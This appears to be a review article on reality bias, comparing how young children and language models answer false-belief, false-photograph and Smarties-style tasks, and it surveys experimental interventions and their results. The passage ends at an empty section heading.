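# Interventions against reality bias in children and language models

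## The error, the tasks and the kinds of remedy

Reality bias is the tendency to answer a question about what someone believes, or about what a picture or text represents, with what is actually the case. When an experimenter asks three-year-old children where a story character will look for an object that somebody else has moved, the children reliably point to where the object is now. Many language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, make the same mistake when they read such a story. Developmental psychologists have been altering the task since the 1980s to see what makes the error go away, and computer scientists began doing much the same with models around 2023.

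### One story and its questions

Mina leaves her keys in a drawer. A camera photographs the keys in the open drawer. While Mina is out, Tom moves the keys to a shelf. An experimenter can now ask where Mina will look for her keys, where the keys are in the photograph, and where the keys are now. The correct answers are the drawer, the drawer and the shelf. A child with a strong reality bias answers "the shelf" to all three questions. The true state of the story is that the keys are on the shelf. Mina's belief and the photograph are outdated representations because each once matched the true state but no longer does.

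The question about Mina is a false-belief task, which tests the ability to judge what someone thinks or will do after something has changed without their knowledge. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the task in 1983 with a story about a boy called Maxi, whose mother moves his chocolate to a different cupboard while he is out. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both of the stories they saw, compared with 57% of four- to six-year-olds and 86% of six- to nine-year-olds, according to the abstract as reproduced in PsychTable's online database entry *Theory of Mind*. Later studies mostly use a simpler version with two characters called Sally and Anne. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* (Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues, 2021) puts the usual age of success at about four and a half to five, citing hundreds of replications and a 2001 meta-analysis.

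The question about the picture is a false-photograph task, which Zaitchik used with three-year-olds in 1990. A false-sign task replaces the camera with a note on the table that reads "keys in drawer". Tom moves the keys without changing the note, and the experimenter asks where the keys are according to the note. The note is a closer match to Mina's belief because it is a claim about the present that has become wrong, while the photograph is still an accurate record of the moment it captured.

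Experimenters add control questions because a single answer is hard to interpret. In the true-belief control, Mina stands in the doorway and watches Tom move the keys, so "the shelf" is the right answer about her. In the matching photograph item, the camera takes its picture after the move, and in the matching note item, Tom corrects the note. Anyone who always names the first location will get these items wrong. Experimenters also ask where Mina put the keys at the beginning, as a memory control, and where the keys are now, as a reality control.

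### Forgetting and the curse of knowledge

A child who has forgotten the drawer can hardly say that Mina will look there. Ghrear and colleagues therefore kept only the 667 of 924 trials on which the child remembered the original location. But forgetting does not explain most of the errors. When Wimmer and Perner's four- to six-year-olds answered wrongly, they had forgotten the first location in only about 20% of cases. Ghrear and colleagues used four boxes, so a child pointing at random among the three wrong ones would have chosen the object's new location about a third of the time. Children who failed after learning where the object had gone chose that box 80% of the time.

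The curse of knowledge is harder to separate from reality bias, and Ghrear and colleagues list "reality bias" among its other names. It is the tendency for people's own knowledge to bias their judgements about someone who knows less. Adults show it too. In *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, Birch and Bloom (2007) told adults that a girl called Vicki had left her violin in a blue container and that someone had moved it while she was out. Some participants learned that it was now in the red container, others only that it was in a different one. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* recounts that those who knew about the red container thought Vicki less likely to look in the blue one first than the others did. These adults plainly understood that beliefs can be false, and their knowledge shifted their estimate of a probability without necessarily producing a wrong answer.

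Photographs show why the two terms should stay apart. A camera has no knowledge, so a child who says that the keys in the photograph are on the shelf is not misjudging anyone's knowledge. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) describes a "realist pull" in such tasks and points out that three-year-olds fail them as well. Children of that age even fail a task with no representation to interpret. An experimenter puts a marble in a box, hides the box and a basket behind a screen, and then moves a second marble from a replica box to a replica basket in front of the screen. The children cannot correctly say where the hidden marble is.

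Reality bias is a pattern of wrong answers. The curse of knowledge is one possible cause, and it applies only to tasks in which somebody knows less than the one answering. Children may fail the Mina and photograph tasks for different reasons. Bloom and German note that older autistic children tend to pass the photograph and screen tasks but still fail the standard false-belief task.

### The same error in language models

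To test a model, researchers usually let it finish the story's last sentence. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 192 short passages to 41 open-weight models, whose learned parameters are public. The character sees the move in half of the passages and misses it in the other half. Each passage stops just before the location, and the model's answer is whichever of the two places it assigns the higher probability. A model that always named the current location would score 50%. The models averaged 56.4% and the best reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Only 14 of the 41 models reliably changed their probabilities depending on what the character knew.

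Larger models do better overall. Trott and colleagues estimate a gain of about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The improvement is more abrupt on a simpler task. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) used stories in which Carol sees Anna paint a cup blue but does not see Ben paint it red. Models with 3 billion parameters answered unreliably or relied on the order of events, models with 7 billion solved the task, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors.

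Larger models do better only if they are trained on enough text. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested versions of two model families saved at successive points in training. The Pythia models, trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), stayed at chance even at 12 billion parameters. Two larger OLMo 2 models, trained on roughly 4 to 5 trillion tokens, rose above chance late in training. Averaged over training, every model scored higher on true-belief than on false-belief passages, as one would expect from reality bias. The largest Pythia model scored 64% and 34% respectively.

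As controls for memory and reality, Rivière and colleagues also had the models complete sentences about where the object was at the start and end of the story. OLMo 2 13B generally learned to complete these correctly before it improved on beliefs, but it still made mistakes about the story. Given the equivalent of "Tom thinks the keys are in the", it favoured the drawer, although Tom had moved the keys out of it himself.

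That last result is the reverse of reality bias, and it turns up elsewhere. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, ran the same passages on 17 open-weight models and found that larger ones do better on false-belief passages and worse on true-belief ones. Much depends on whether the final sentence runs "Mina goes to get the keys from the" or "Mina thinks the keys are in the". These are the percentages correct for OLMo 2 at the end of pre-training, the long first phase of learning from text:

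| Parameters | False belief, "goes to get" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25 | 29 | 77 | 75 |
| 7 billion | 4 | 56 | 100 | 69 |
| 13 billion | 54 | 94 | 90 | 19 |
| 32 billion | 83 | 98 | 75 | 35 |

Each cell covers 48 passages. With "goes to get", the 7-billion-parameter model shows almost pure reality bias, naming the current location in 46 false-belief passages and all 48 true-belief passages. With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model names the earlier location in 45 false-belief passages (94%), but also in 39 true-belief passages, where the character watched the move. The false-belief score alone therefore overstates how well this model has solved the problem.

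Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that the verb "thinks" itself affects the models' answers, because writers tend to use "she thinks" when the belief may well be wrong, and a model can pick up that association. To test this, they computed the difference between a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's internal activations under the "thinks" and "goes to get" wordings. Adding that difference while the model read "goes to get" passages raised its accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones. Across the 17 models, training to follow instructions reduced the dependence on wording, while further training for reasoning increased it. In data from Trott and colleagues, "thinks" shifts human readers' answers in the same direction, by an amount near the middle of the range for the models.

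Larger models do not always do better in other settings either. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tests models speaking as a character who lacks some piece of information. Within two open-weight families, larger models leak that information more, though five of six recent proprietary models rarely leak it. The plain error about Mina now seems to occur mainly in smaller open-weight models. In stronger models, the remaining error depends heavily on wording and format.

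### Kinds of remedy

One approach is to hide the true state. The experimenter tells the child that Tom moved the keys but not where he put them. The counterpart for models is perspective filtering, in which someone deletes from the story whatever Mina did not witness, then asks the model about her. The model can also do the deleting itself, as in a prompting method called SimToM. A milder version, salience reduction, leaves the shelf in the story but makes it less prominent.

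Hiding the shelf may also remove the wrong answer along with the distraction. Steele and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter model what one character thinks another believes about a cup's colour. When the text contained both the believed and the true colour, the model was right 28% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing between the two. When the text contained only one colour, the model was right 94% of the time, because it only had to copy that colour. The four boxes in Ghrear and colleagues' experiment guard against this problem, since a child who does not know where the object went can still point to a wrong box.

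A second approach leaves the true state alone and makes the earlier belief more prominent, for instance by keeping in front of the child a picture of the keys in the drawer. Bloom and German list such memory aids, less noticeable moves of the object and clearer questions among the changes that often let three-year-olds pass. Some psychologists take these passes as evidence that the children understood false belief all along and that the standard task overloads them. Alison Gopnik, who holds that children's understanding of the mind changes fundamentally at around four, sees at best fragile and fragmentary understanding in some children under some conditions. Bloom and German concede that the changes to the task might lower the age of success by only six months to a year, which a defender of Gopnik's view can accommodate by placing the fundamental change earlier.

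The other two approaches are marking the time and reasoning aloud. Marking the time means giving each event a time, so that Mina puts the keys away at nine, Tom moves them at ten, and the question is about what Mina saw at nine. For models, reasoning aloud usually means chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out who saw what before naming a location.

Sometimes a clearer question is enough to correct the error. In tasks that don't involve stories, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) documents models that check whether a belief the user has just stated is true, when they should confirm that the user holds it. Adding one instruction raises their accuracy, which suggests that part of the error comes from misunderstanding the task.

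### Two senses of transfer

A remedy that helps with Mina may or may not help with the photograph and the note. Researchers can test for such transfer in two ways, and the results mean different things.

The same change may help on both tasks. Suppose children answer better about Mina when nobody tells them where Tom put the keys. An experimenter can leave out the same detail when asking about the photograph. If children improve there too, knowing about the shelf was probably interfering with both answers, and an explanation purely in terms of minds is too narrow. If they improve only on the question about Mina, that favours the curse of knowledge in its strict sense, provided they had room to improve on the photograph question.

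Alternatively, training on one task may improve performance on another. A child might practise with notes over several sessions, with feedback, and then answer questions about Mina without help. Similarly, a model might be trained further on belief stories and then tested on photographs. The second task is unchanged, so any improvement must come from a change in the learner. A comparison group must practise something unrelated, because children may also improve with age or from taking the same kind of test twice.

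Neither result implies the other. Leaving out the shelf may help on both tasks only because it removes the wrong answer from both, and a child who benefits may have learned nothing that lasts. Training can teach a habit instead of understanding. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, give the example of a robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. It would pass the mirror test, a standard test of self-recognition, without recognising itself. Similarly, a learner who had picked up the rule "name the first place" would answer correctly about the note, Mina and the photograph. This would look like excellent transfer, but the rule would give the wrong answer if Mina watched Tom move the keys or the camera took its picture after the move.

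## Taking the true state out of view

### When the object is gone

Suppose that Mina leaves chocolate in the drawer instead of keys, and that Tom eats it while she is out. The correct answer to where she will look is still the drawer, but the chocolate no longer has a location that could draw the child away from that answer. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, estimated how much this helps by pooling the results of 178 studies. They analysed 591 conditions, each consisting of one group of children doing one version of the task. For each condition, they recorded the proportion of correct answers and coded the task's features, including whether the object was still present when the child heard the question, whether somebody had moved it to trick the character, and whether the child had helped to move it. Two people independently coded 94 of the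 conditions and agreed 97% of the time.

The main analysis used 362 conditions about another person's belief in which nearly all the children passed the control questions. Age alone gave this equation, where p is the proportion correct:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −3.96 + 0.09 × age in months

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. At 44 months the right side is zero, so the odds are 1 to 1 and children are right half the time. If the object is gone, the odds are 2.17 times as high. They become 2.17 to 1 at 44 months, and 2.17 divided by 3.17 is about 68%. The same multiplication along the curve gives:

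| Age in months | Percentage correct, from age alone | Percentage correct with odds 2.17 times as high |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 22 | 38 |
| 44 | 50 | 68 |
| 56 | 75 | 86 |

Two other changes helped nearly as much. A story in which somebody moves the object to trick the character raises the odds by a factor of 1.90. Having the child make the move, such as by swapping the crayons in a crayon box for sweets, raises them by a factor of 1.96. Either change would take a group at 50% to about 66%. But the two overlap, and when Wellman and colleagues put the features into one model, the child's participation had no reliable effect of its own, while the estimate for removing the object rose to 2.63.

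Wellman and colleagues based their main argument on the finding that none of these three effects depended on age. If three-year-olds already understand false belief and the standard task merely overloads them, an easier task should help them more than it helps older children, who can cope with the load. It should also lift them above chance, including the youngest children as well as those about to pass anyway. The pooled data matched none of these predictions. The effect of mentioning time in the question did depend on age, but it helped only the older children. Even a statistical combination of the most helpful features (a trick, no object, and the character's belief stated or pictured) produced reliable success only from 40 months, compared with 48 months for the tasks overall. Wellman and colleagues concluded that children's concept of belief itself changes between about two and a half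 and five.

The youngest children's scores fit that conclusion. Nearly all the tasks offered two possible answers, so a child with no idea of belief and no current location to name would have to guess, and would be right half the time. Removing the object raised the youngest children's scores from below chance to about chance, as one would expect if it took away the wrong answer but the children had no idea of belief. Woolley (1995) came close to the ideal easy task by combining a trick, an absent object and active participation, but children with an average age of 39 months still answered only 14 of 38 questions correctly.

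The benefit of removing the object is also hard to isolate in a single experiment. In *Discrimination of False Response from Object Reality in False Belief Test*, Süngü and Alıcı (2025) showed videos of a doll putting a ball in a basket to 150 Turkish children aged three to six. In the standard version, 32% answered correctly. In another, the doll asks the experimenter to move the ball to a box and leaves, and the experimenter takes the ball away. The correct answer is then that the doll will look in the box, and 44% gave it. In a further version, the doll makes the same request but the ball stays in the basket, in view, and about 50% answered correctly. Süngü and Alıcı attribute the gain to the ball's absence, but the request probably explains it better. Even when the ball was taken away, 42% answered with the true state, saying that the doll would look outside the scene or that the ball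 was gone. Among the 22 children under four, correct answers rose only from two to four.

### Keeping the new location secret

An experimenter can also keep the object in the story but withhold its new location. Ghrear and colleagues did this in their four-box experiment with 230 children. Sally puts her ball in the purple box and goes home, and Ryan hides it somewhere else. The experimenter points to the other three boxes as places where it might be. In half of the stories, the experimenter then says that the ball is in the blue box, and in the other half, that nobody knows where Ryan hid it. Each child heard two stories of each kind.

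Three-year-olds had an estimated 26% chance of answering correctly when they knew where the ball was, and 58% when they did not. Guessing would give 25%. Four-year-olds and a combined group of five- and six-year-olds scored between 50% and 60% on both kinds of story. So the youngest group did as well as the oldest when the children didn't know the location. Ghrear and colleagues conclude that the improvement usually seen between ages three and five comes more from a weakening curse of knowledge than from a new concept of belief. Birch had proposed this alternative explanation in *When Knowledge Is a Curse* (2005).

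Wellman and colleagues looked for this age pattern and did not find it. Withholding the location multiplied three-year-olds' odds of success by 3.91 (95% confidence interval 1.64 to 9.31). For five- and six-year-olds, the figure was about 0.94, or no effect. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because their meta-analysis left out conditions in which children had no idea of the true state. Its figure of 2.17 comes from stories in which the child knows that the chocolate has been eaten, and so can still be certain that looking in the drawer is pointless.

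The age difference calls for caution, though, because it is reliable only between the youngest and oldest groups. The four-year-olds fell in between, and their gain did not differ reliably from the three-year-olds'. The older children also did badly for their age. On two-box tasks, according to Ghrear and colleagues, five-year-olds are right about 65% of the time and six-year-olds about 75%. They point out that a guess is less likely to be right when there are more boxes, and cite an experiment by Fabricius and Khalil in which children of about five scored 71% with two boxes and 55% with three. So the three-year-olds caught up with a group that was struggling. And if the curse of knowledge were the main obstacle, hiding the location should have corrected some of the older children's many errors, but it did not. Something else caused those errors, and it may affect three-year-olds too.

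The three-year-olds in this experiment were 41.5 months old on average, close to the age at which children in the meta-analysis stop doing worse than chance. Their success is therefore weak evidence about much younger children. Ghrear and colleagues describe a study of two-and-a-half-year-olds by Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon (2016). The children first practised answering "where" questions by pointing at pictures. They then heard that a boy had taken a girl's apple away, but not where he had taken it. They correctly pointed to the place where she would look, whereas children who knew the apple's new location tended to point to that location. However, Call and Tomasello (1999) found that a task with an unknown location was as hard as the standard one, even for four-year-olds, although their procedure was very different and may have been difficult for other reasons.

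### Whether hiding the truth removes the test

Wellman and colleagues excluded conditions with an unknown true state because nobody can then say whether the character's belief is false. That reason does not quite apply to Sally, because the child knows that the ball has left the purple box and so Sally must be wrong if she thinks it is there. The harder problem is that the purple box is the only one the story definitely connects with the ball, so a child could point to it without considering Sally at all. Using four boxes makes lucky guesses less likely, but it does not stop children from choosing the purple box for this reason.

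A true-belief control could detect the shortcut. Sally would watch Ryan hide the ball while a screen blocked the child's view. Sally would then know to look in one of the other three boxes, but a child who was only naming the ball's last known place would still choose the purple one. All four of Ghrear and colleagues' stories involved false beliefs.

Two older experiments, both described by Wellman and colleagues, show how much the shortcut can matter. Sheffield, Sosa and Hudson (1993) let children discover that a red box and a green box were both empty. Cookie Monster then came in and said he thought his cookie was in the red box, and the experimenter asked the children where he thought it was. Children of 30 and 36 months were right more than 85% of the time, far above others of their age, but they only had to repeat what they had just heard. Flavell and colleagues (1990) showed three-year-olds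 a blue cup, put it behind a screen, and had a woman called Ellie say she thought the cup was white. Repeating what they heard would have worked here too, but the children systematically answered that Ellie thought it was blue. Knowing the true state evidently interferes a great deal, so a correct answer given without that knowledge is weak evidence of understanding.

A fairer test would make the child less certain of the true state without hiding it. Zaitchik-Samet devised such a test in *On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task* (1989) and published it separately as Zaitchik (1991). She wanted to know which part of the standard task is hard for three-year-olds. They might struggle to believe that what a person has seen could mislead that person, or to treat a formerly true belief as false. Or seeing the object in its new place might make them too certain of the truth to set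 it aside.

The 96 children in her study, half aged three and half aged four, watched puppet plays. A third of them saw the standard story. In the other two versions, one puppet announced in advance that it would lie to another about where an object was, so the second puppet's belief came only from what it was told and had never been true. The lying puppet told the child the real location in both versions, but showed the object there in only one. If either of the first two explanations were right, three-year-olds should have passed both versions. They passed only when they had heard about the true location without seeing the object there, which supports the third explanation.

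This result avoids much of the trouble with unknown locations, because the child has been told a true location, the victim's belief is plainly false, and a wrong answer is available. Children repeating the liar's words can't explain the difference either, because the liar said the same thing whether or not the child saw the object. However, some three-year-olds may not have fully believed what they heard about the true location, which would make the competing answer weaker than it looks.

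Earlier findings were mixed. Zaitchik-Samet reports that in a similar lying story used by Johnson and Maratsos (1977), three-year-olds answered correctly 53% of the time after hearing the true location and 29% after seeing it. After those who failed were told the story again, the figures were 86% and 39%. One group had only nine children and the other seven. Wellman and Bartsch told three-year-olds both where the object was and where the character thought it was, and the children were right only 16% of the time. Hearing the truth is therefore not enough to make the task easy, though Zaitchik-Samet suggested that it might be necessary.

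### Tracking ignorance instead of belief

Some psychologists doubt that passing the standard task shows an understanding of belief. A child might reason that Mina did not see the move, so she does not know where the keys are and will look in the wrong place. With only a drawer and a shelf to choose from, the wrong place is the drawer. The child would then answer correctly without working out what Mina believes. Psychologists call this perceptual access reasoning.

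A third location can expose it. Pesch, Semenov and Carlson (2020), in *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind*, told 85 four- and five-year-olds about Anna, who watches her father put chocolate in a blue box and then move it to a red one. She leaves, and he moves it to a white one. Anna should look in the red box. A child who thinks only that she will be wrong has no reason to prefer red to blue. These are the children's answers, in per cent:

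| Age | Red (where Anna last saw it) | Blue (the first place) | White (where it is) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 29 | 63 | 7 |
| Five | 57 | 33 | 9 |

Both age groups did well on the standard two-box story. With three boxes, the four-year-olds almost never showed reality bias, but most still answered incorrectly. They were also no better than chance on a true-belief story in which a girl watches her father move her toy and then leaves the room. The ignorance account can explain this failure if children think anyone who has been away no longer knows where the toy is.

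Other researchers argue that these tests underestimate what children understand. One argument is that an easy true-belief question sounds like a trick, particularly just after a false-belief question. Four-year-olds have done better when experimenters ask the true-belief question first or explain that some questions are meant for younger children. Another is that earlier three-box studies used confusing yes-or-no questions. Pesch and colleagues asked open questions about the boxes and still found low scores. Task order made no difference to their true-belief results, although only 20 children started with the true-belief tasks. They also tested whether a third box overloads working memory. After they controlled for age, memory scores predicted answers on only one of the four harder tasks.

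The ignorance account does not fit the results perfectly either. It predicts an even split between red and blue, but more than twice as many four-year-olds chose blue as red. This pattern looks more like a habit of naming the first place. In a version about a plaster box with surprising contents, the same children were right 44% of the time and named the true contents 41% of the time, so reality bias had returned. Four-year-olds seem to use several strategies, depending on the task.

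Hiding the location makes these strategies harder to tell apart. In the story about Sally's ball, a child who wants to name a wrong box has three to choose from when the ball is known to be in the blue one. When the location is hidden, the only box certain to be wrong is the purple one, where Sally thinks the ball is. A child who understands only that Sally doesn't know where the ball is, and so names a wrong box, would therefore pass. The three-year-olds' 58% shows that knowing the location was interfering with their answers, but not that they were reasoning about what Sally believed.

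### A pull measured by degrees

Adults showed a similar interference in the violin experiment in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*. After moving the violin, Vicki's sister rearranges the four containers so that the red one stands where the blue one was. *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt, 2014) reports the original experiment's figures. Adults who knew that the violin was in the red container put the chance of Vicki looking there first at 34%, compared with 23% among those who did not know where it was. Their estimates for the blue container were 59% and 71%, respectively. Adults who knew that the violin was in the purple container, a less plausible place for Vicki to look, showed no such bias.

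Each group had only about 50 people, and later studies have found a smaller effect. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt ran seven experiments with larger groups and estimated the effect of knowing at 0.20 standard deviations, less than half the original 0.47. In the largest, the estimates for the red container were 22% and 17%. In two of the seven, knowing that the violin was in the purple container also raised estimates for the red one, which a simple pull towards the truth cannot explain. Bridgers and Frank, in *Replication of 'The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning about False Beliefs'*, found no significant effect among 225 adults online. They had chosen that number to detect an effect as large as the original, and a sample that small would usually miss an effect of 0.20. The adult bias is probably real but small, so it is weak evidence that adults and three-year-olds struggle to a similar degree.

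The sandbox task measures the pull at any age on one scale. Sommerville, Bernstein and Meltzoff (2013), in *Measuring Beliefs in Centimeters*, used a box a metre and a half long, filled with polystyrene pieces. A character buries an object and leaves, and someone else reburies it 36 centimetres away. After 20 seconds spent looking for Waldo in a picture book, the participant points to where the character will look. The score is the distance by which the answer strays from the first spot towards the second. On separate trials, participants instead had to remember where the character had put the object before leaving. The average errors towards the object's current location, in centimetres, were:

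| Age group | Where the character will look | Where the object was at first |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year-olds | 31.6 | 25.4 |
| Five-year-olds | 27.2 | 22.6 |
| Adults | 8.9 | 0.7 |

Children who passed the standard false-belief task showed less bias on the belief question, even after Sommerville and colleagues controlled for age and errors on the memory question, so the scale and the standard task measure something in common. The scale also detects bias in five-year-olds, most of whom pass the standard task. The wording may be partly responsible for this bias, since the experimenter calls both spots "here". Sommerville and colleagues cite a study by Low and Simpson (2012) in which 80% of four-year-olds passed their first trial when the two hiding places had distinct names, compared with 33% when both were called "here". Ghrear and colleagues also called every box "here", which may partly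 explain why their older children did so poorly.

The memory question is relevant to the comparison with photographs because it concerns an outdated location, not anyone's mind. Adults answered it almost perfectly, so their remaining error on the belief question seems to involve taking another person's perspective. Children strayed about four-fifths as far on the memory question as on the belief question, and for five-year-olds the difference was not reliable, so much of their reality bias in this task may have little to do with minds. However, the five-year-olds who remembered the first spot well strayed about as far on the belief question as those who remembered it badly (25.5 and 28.3 centimetres). There were only 20 of these children, but the result suggests that poor memory is not the whole explanation.

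Psychologists also disagree about why knowing the true state causes errors. Setoh and colleagues think that young children cannot stop themselves from pointing to where the object is. Ghrear and colleagues argue that people mistake the ease with which information comes to mind for a sign that others know it too. They cite experiments in which children overestimated how many of their peers would know a fact only when the answer they had just learned was familiar. Birch and Bloom likewise found, in *Children Are Cursed* (2003), that three- to five-year-olds misjudged what another person knew only when the children knew more than that person.

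Both explanations predict that hiding the shelf will help with the question about Mina, so the experiments with hidden locations don't show which is right. Hiding the shelf for the photograph question could, but Ghrear and colleagues asked only about people. Children's errors on the sandbox memory question suggest that it would probably help somewhat with the photograph. That evidence is indirect, because nobody in the sandbox experiment hid the object's new location.

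## Making the earlier belief or the character more prominent

An experimenter can also strengthen the competing belief while leaving the child fully aware of the true state. Many such experiments use the Smarties task, which tests children on their own outdated belief. The child says that a tube of Smarties, a British brand of sweets, contains Smarties. The experimenter opens it to reveal pencils, closes it again and asks what the child thought was inside at first. Barreau and Morton (1999), in *Pulling smarties out of a bag*, report that 70% of three-year-olds answer "pencils", although they said "Smarties" less than ten seconds earlier.

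### Posting a picture of the belief

In 1991, Mitchell and Lacohée added a step before the pencils appear. After saying "Smarties", the child picks out a picture of Smarties and posts it into a toy postbox, where it stays out of sight. The experimenter then reveals the pencils, closes the tube and asks what the child thought was in it when posting the picture. Children who posted the Smarties picture were more likely to report their earlier belief than children in a control condition, who posted a picture of a cartoon character. Freeman and Lacohée found the same in 1995. Most children in their study answered correctly after posting the relevant picture, while posting the cartoon character improved answers only slightly and unreliably.

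Lacohée later had some children post real Smarties, and in one experiment they could eat the sweets. Some insisted, while eating them, that they had thought the tube contained pencils. Barreau and Morton report success rates from this work of 30% on the standard task, 44% with real Smarties and 86% with the picture. Children remembered what they had posted equally well with real Smarties and with the picture, so the picture did not help simply by being easier to remember.

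Mitchell explains the benefit of posting with what he calls the reality masking hypothesis. *Realism and Representation in Children's Early Conception of Mind* (Saltmarsh, 1995) describes it as the idea that young children have some understanding of beliefs but attend first to the physical world, which matters more to their survival. On this account, posting a picture helps because it gives the child's earlier belief a physical presence, which the pencils already have. But the hypothesis does not explain why real Smarties helped so little, since they are at least as physical as a picture of them.

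Barreau and Morton suggest that when the pencils appear, "pencils in the tube" overwrites "Smarties in the tube" in the child's mind, unless the child has already stored the earlier version as a memory of a completed event. Posting a picture can prompt the child to store that memory, because the picture can stand for the very Smarties supposedly in the tube. Real Smarties in the child's hand are obviously different ones, so the child remembers posting them as a separate event.

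Barreau and Morton tested this idea on 30 children aged between three years two months and four and a half. Once a child had said that the tube contained Smarties, the experimenter emptied it into a bag without showing what came out, showed the child the empty tube, and put it away. The child said that the bag contained Smarties, and the experimenter revealed marbles. When asked about the bag, 10 children correctly reported both their earlier belief and the true contents, while 18 did so for the tube. Barreau and Morton conclude that putting the tube away had given the children time to store their first belief. But the children had never seen marbles in the tube, and it was empty when they answered. The true contents therefore competed less with the earlier belief for the tube than for the bag, which could explain the difference without any appeal to memory.

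Eight children in this experiment made an error that is harder to explain as a simple reality bias. They swapped the answers about the bag, saying that they had thought it contained marbles and that it really contained Smarties. They evidently remembered the earlier belief but could not match it to the right question. Seven of these eight were right about the tube, compared with two of the 12 who made other errors about the bag. Researchers usually exclude children who get the reality question wrong, so most studies would have missed this group.

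### Recalling a belief or naming a picture

A child who has posted a picture of Smarties and is then asked about posting it might say "Smarties" only because the picture showed Smarties. Zelazo and Boseovski (2001) raise this possibility in *Video Reminders in a Representational Change Task* and point out that the picture helped in Freeman and Lacohée's study only if the question mentioned the posting.

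Mitchell and Lacohée answered that children who posted the cartoon character did not go on to say they had thought the character was in the tube, so they were not just naming whatever they had posted. Freeman and Lacohée added that a picture of an egg helped children with an egg box more than a real boiled egg did, although both are called an egg. Zelazo and Boseovski find neither point decisive. Children may have rejected the cartoon character because it is an implausible thing to find in a sweet tube. They may also be readier to name a pictured egg than a real one, because adults often ask small children to name what is in a picture.

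The effect has also been hard to repeat, and Mitchell himself failed twice. Robinson, Riggs and Samuel (1996) had children draw what they thought was in the container, and most could later say what they had drawn but not what they had believed. In an earlier experiment by Riggs and Robinson, a character came back after someone had swapped a red mug for a white one. Children did no better at judging his belief when he announced that he thought the mug was red. However, *Does a photographic cue facilitate false belief performance in subjects with autism?* (1998) reports that posting helped autistic children, children with learning disabilities and typically developing children.

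Reminders other than pictures have the same ambiguity. Saltmarsh describes experiments in which Emma Steverson suggested to children who had failed the task that they had thought there were Smarties in the box. Many agreed, although they rejected the suggestion that they had expected jelly babies. But when Steverson suggested to children who normally passed that they had expected pencils, many agreed too. Agreeing with a plausible suggestion is therefore poor evidence that a child remembers the belief.

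In *Acting and Planning on the Basis of a False Belief*, Atance and O'Neill used the child's own action as a reminder of the earlier belief. Three-year-olds who thought that a crayon box contained crayons went to fetch paper to draw on, then learned that the box contained candles. Children who could not recall their belief also could not correctly explain why they had fetched the paper. This suggests that a physical trace of the belief, in this case the paper, is not enough to bring it back.

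### Replaying the child's own words

A video of the child saying "Smarties" is a more direct reminder than a picture. Saltmarsh filmed children as they said what was in a closed box, revealed the unexpected contents, and played the film back before asking about the earlier answer or belief. In some experiments, the film stopped just before the child named the contents. Zelazo and Boseovski ran a similar study in which the control group watched a woman say an unrelated word. These are the percentages of correct answers:

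| Study and number of children | Film includes the child's answer | Question | Without the film | With the film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saltmarsh, 85 | No | What they said | 53 | 65 |
| Saltmarsh, 46 | No | What they said | 39 | 76 |
| Saltmarsh, 41 | No | What they said | 20 | 41 |
| Saltmarsh, the same 41 | Yes | What they said | 20 | 49 |
| Saltmarsh, 30 | Yes | What they said | 37 | 73 |
| Saltmarsh, 37 | Yes | What they said | 30 | 70 |
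| Saltmarsh, 34 | Yes | What they thought | 21 | 62 |
| Zelazo and Boseovski, 38 | Yes | What they thought | 25 | 23 |

All of Saltmarsh's gains with the complete film were statistically reliable, but only one of the three with the shortened film was. The thesis appears to have swapped the labels on the results for the groups of 37 and 34, so the table above assigns them by group size. The shortened film matters because children could not have copied an answer from it. Saltmarsh also checked for copying with the complete film by asking another 28 children what had actually been in the box at the start, and only one repeated the mistaken answer from the film. So the children were not repeating the last word they had heard regardless of the question, although some may still have taken "what did you think?" as a request for the word on the film.

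Zelazo and Boseovski used a stricter test. They first taught the children that a camera records what people do and say, and excluded those who did not learn this. Each child then saw four misleading containers and had to answer correctly on at least three to pass. An answer counted only if the child was also right about the true contents. After watching themselves, 71% of the children passed when asked what they had said on television, but only 19% passed when asked what they had thought, compared with 18% of the control group. Waiting ten minutes before showing the film, so that the true contents might fade from the child's mind, made no difference.

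In a second experiment with 19 children, 68% passed when asked what they had said in the television recording, but only 16% passed when asked what they had thought, and 21% when asked what they had said before the experimenter opened the box. Unless the question was about the recording, the children had about as much trouble reporting their outdated statements as their outdated beliefs.

Even then, children who watched themselves showed reality bias. They correctly reported their own word 74% of the time, while children in the control group correctly reported the woman's word 93% of the time. In 19 of their 22 errors, the children who watched themselves said that they had named the true contents on the film, even though they had heard the correct answer moments before.

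Nobody has established why the two sets of results differ. Saltmarsh and Mitchell published further successes in 1999, including one with a question that did not mention the camera, so the wording alone cannot be the reason. It might matter that Zelazo and Boseovski asked two questions in a row, first what the child had said on television and then about the belief. A child who had just answered "Smarties" might assume that the next question called for a different answer. Saltmarsh asked a single question after each film. She also tested each child on fewer boxes and did not require a correct answer about the true contents, so her scoring was less demanding.

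### Keeping the character in view

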